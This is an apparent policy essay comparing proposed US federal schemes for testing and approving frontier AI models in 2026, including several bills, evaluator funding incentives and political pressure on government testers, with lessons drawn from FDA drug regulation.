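The idea reached the White House in the spring of 2026. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had played down the dangers of AI for months, but changed its tone after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Talk of an "FDA for AI" followed, but in May the administration postponed a planned order.

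Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order told agencies to write a framework under which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order stated that this did not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. In July, a proposal for an industry-funded watchdog circulated. The administration produced its testing framework in August but did not publish it.

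The July hacking incident and industry leaders' calls for a slowdown did not change Trump's view of regulation. On September 14 he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Later that month he and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary accord, which relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

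Anthropic reached an agreement with METR about a month after promising embedded evaluators, and OpenAI took two months to sign its agreements. A developer that starts looking in December might have a signed contract by the deadline, but its auditor would have had no time to do the audit.

### Three bills

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing centre.

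| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Stage in early December | Draft text for discussion | Introduced December 3 | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Who pays the testers | The government, as their employer | Unclear | Developers, at least for yearly audits in the July text |
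| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems too dangerous | The regulator, which must approve each release | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

MONITOR is the closest to drug approval, because a model stays off the market until the regulator agrees to its release. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer can release a model unless the Commerce Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because FRONTIER would then allow a release that MONITOR would block.

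The July FRONTIER text also lets each evaluator propose its own tests. The Commerce Department must judge those tests adequate before granting a licence, but Hashim and colleagues note that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Two evaluators could therefore hold similar models to different standards, as FDA divisions have done with borderline drugs.

The SAFE AI draft would go furthest. Government staff would test models before developers used them internally and before release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. But most of the rules would take effect only after 18 months, and developers will release many new models in that time.

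Another bill, the American AI Security Act, was introduced on November 10. According to MeriTalk, it would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model and let it take another 30. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The 1938 drug law worked in a similar way. An application took effect after 60 days unless FDA objected, and the reviewer who held up thalidomide did so by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Under a rule like this, an agency with too few testers to finish its reviews on time would let models be released without them.

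The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also argues that a required test is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It suggests that with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes starting with government testing and letting approved private firms take over if a good market develops. That order seems sensible, because a new agency that has never tested a model would struggle to judge whether a private firm had tested one well.

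Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. FDA has never had to show an imminent risk of death to refuse a drug. On November 30 Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a stronger law, with independent tests and government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also suggested developers might have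 to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

### State laws and the next Congress

California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for the most advanced models. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains that the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from passing new laws on outside audits, among other things. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's reworked version would override only weaker state laws. Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

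The history of drug lawsuits supports leaving states that freedom. Diana Levine could sue under state law over a label that FDA had approved, but federal law blocked similar claims by patients who took generic drugs. Congress could avoid the same inconsistency for AI by stating that approval of a model does not protect its developer from lawsuits over harm.

None of the bills is likely to pass this year, and any that don't will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A bill that Trump opposed would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor.

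### Evaluators whom developers pay

The July FRONTIER text requires a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety policy. The developer hires and may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Private evaluators doing the separate assessments would need a licence, which they would get only by showing that they were independent of the AI industry. GAO, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether the evaluators stayed independent, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

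The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, expects competition to keep evaluators honest. It says developers will avoid evaluators known to be slow, incompetent or expensive, and that the Commerce Department can revoke the licences of any that do biased or shoddy work. But developers may also avoid evaluators known for failing models.

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from each of ten developers. If it fails a model, it may lose that developer's $10 million. If it wrongly passes a model and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $100 million. The evaluator can expect to earn more by being lenient whenever the chance of being caught is below one in ten. That chance may be low, because a dangerous ability can go unnoticed for years. The government could raise it to one in ten by retesting one model in five at random, if retests caught half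 of the wrongly passed models.

The fees that drug companies pay FDA raise a milder version of this problem, because a company can't choose its reviewer. The monitors whom sponsors hire to visit trial sites are a closer comparison, and sponsors never told FDA about the six dishonest investigators. But AstraZeneca also paid the committee that watched its vaccine trial, and the members still took their warning to health officials, so the company could not keep it private.

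Anthropic's draft would ban paying evaluators based on their results and give them 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent danger. The reporting duty is worth copying. The ban would prevent the crudest kind of bias, but evaluators would still have a reason to favor developers whose contracts they want renewed.

A better arrangement would have developers pay a levy to the government, which would then choose the evaluator. If testing needed 300 people at $500,000 each, it would cost $150 million a year, or $30 million for each of five developers. That is less than 1% of the AI spending threshold for an outside assessment under FRONTIER. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan to license AI companies would fund a new regulator from licence fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would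 need to set any such levy by formula, or developers would gain the bargaining power that drug companies have over FDA's commitments.

### Testers who answer to the White House

Government evaluators have no paying client, but they are open to political pressure. In November a news report described CAISI's staff as answering informally to the White House, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If both accounts are right, the White House already has some of a licensing agency's influence, without a legal standard or a duty to explain its decisions.

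FDA is not independent of politicians, since the president can dismiss its commissioner. But an official who overrules the agency's reviewers usually leaves a record, which protects its decisions. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, stopped FDA from letting girls of any age buy the morning-after pill Plan B One-Step without a prescription. FDA's commissioner published a statement saying that the agency's scientists had found the pill safe. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the restrictions lifted and called the secretary's decision politically motivated.

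An informal instruction to CAISI would leave much less to challenge. Officials could press its staff to be lenient with a favoured company or to delay a rival's model, and outsiders might see only a release date. Putting approval into law would not fix this by itself, because the SAFE AI draft would give the power to block a model to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can also dismiss.

Congress could require CAISI to write down its findings before any political official sees them, and to name anyone who overrules them. FDA's poor records of its meetings with Biogen suggest that the law should also require a log of CAISI's contacts with the White House and developers. Some findings would have to stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a virus could be dangerous. In those cases, CAISI could publish its decision and give the full review to the congressional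 committees that oversee it.
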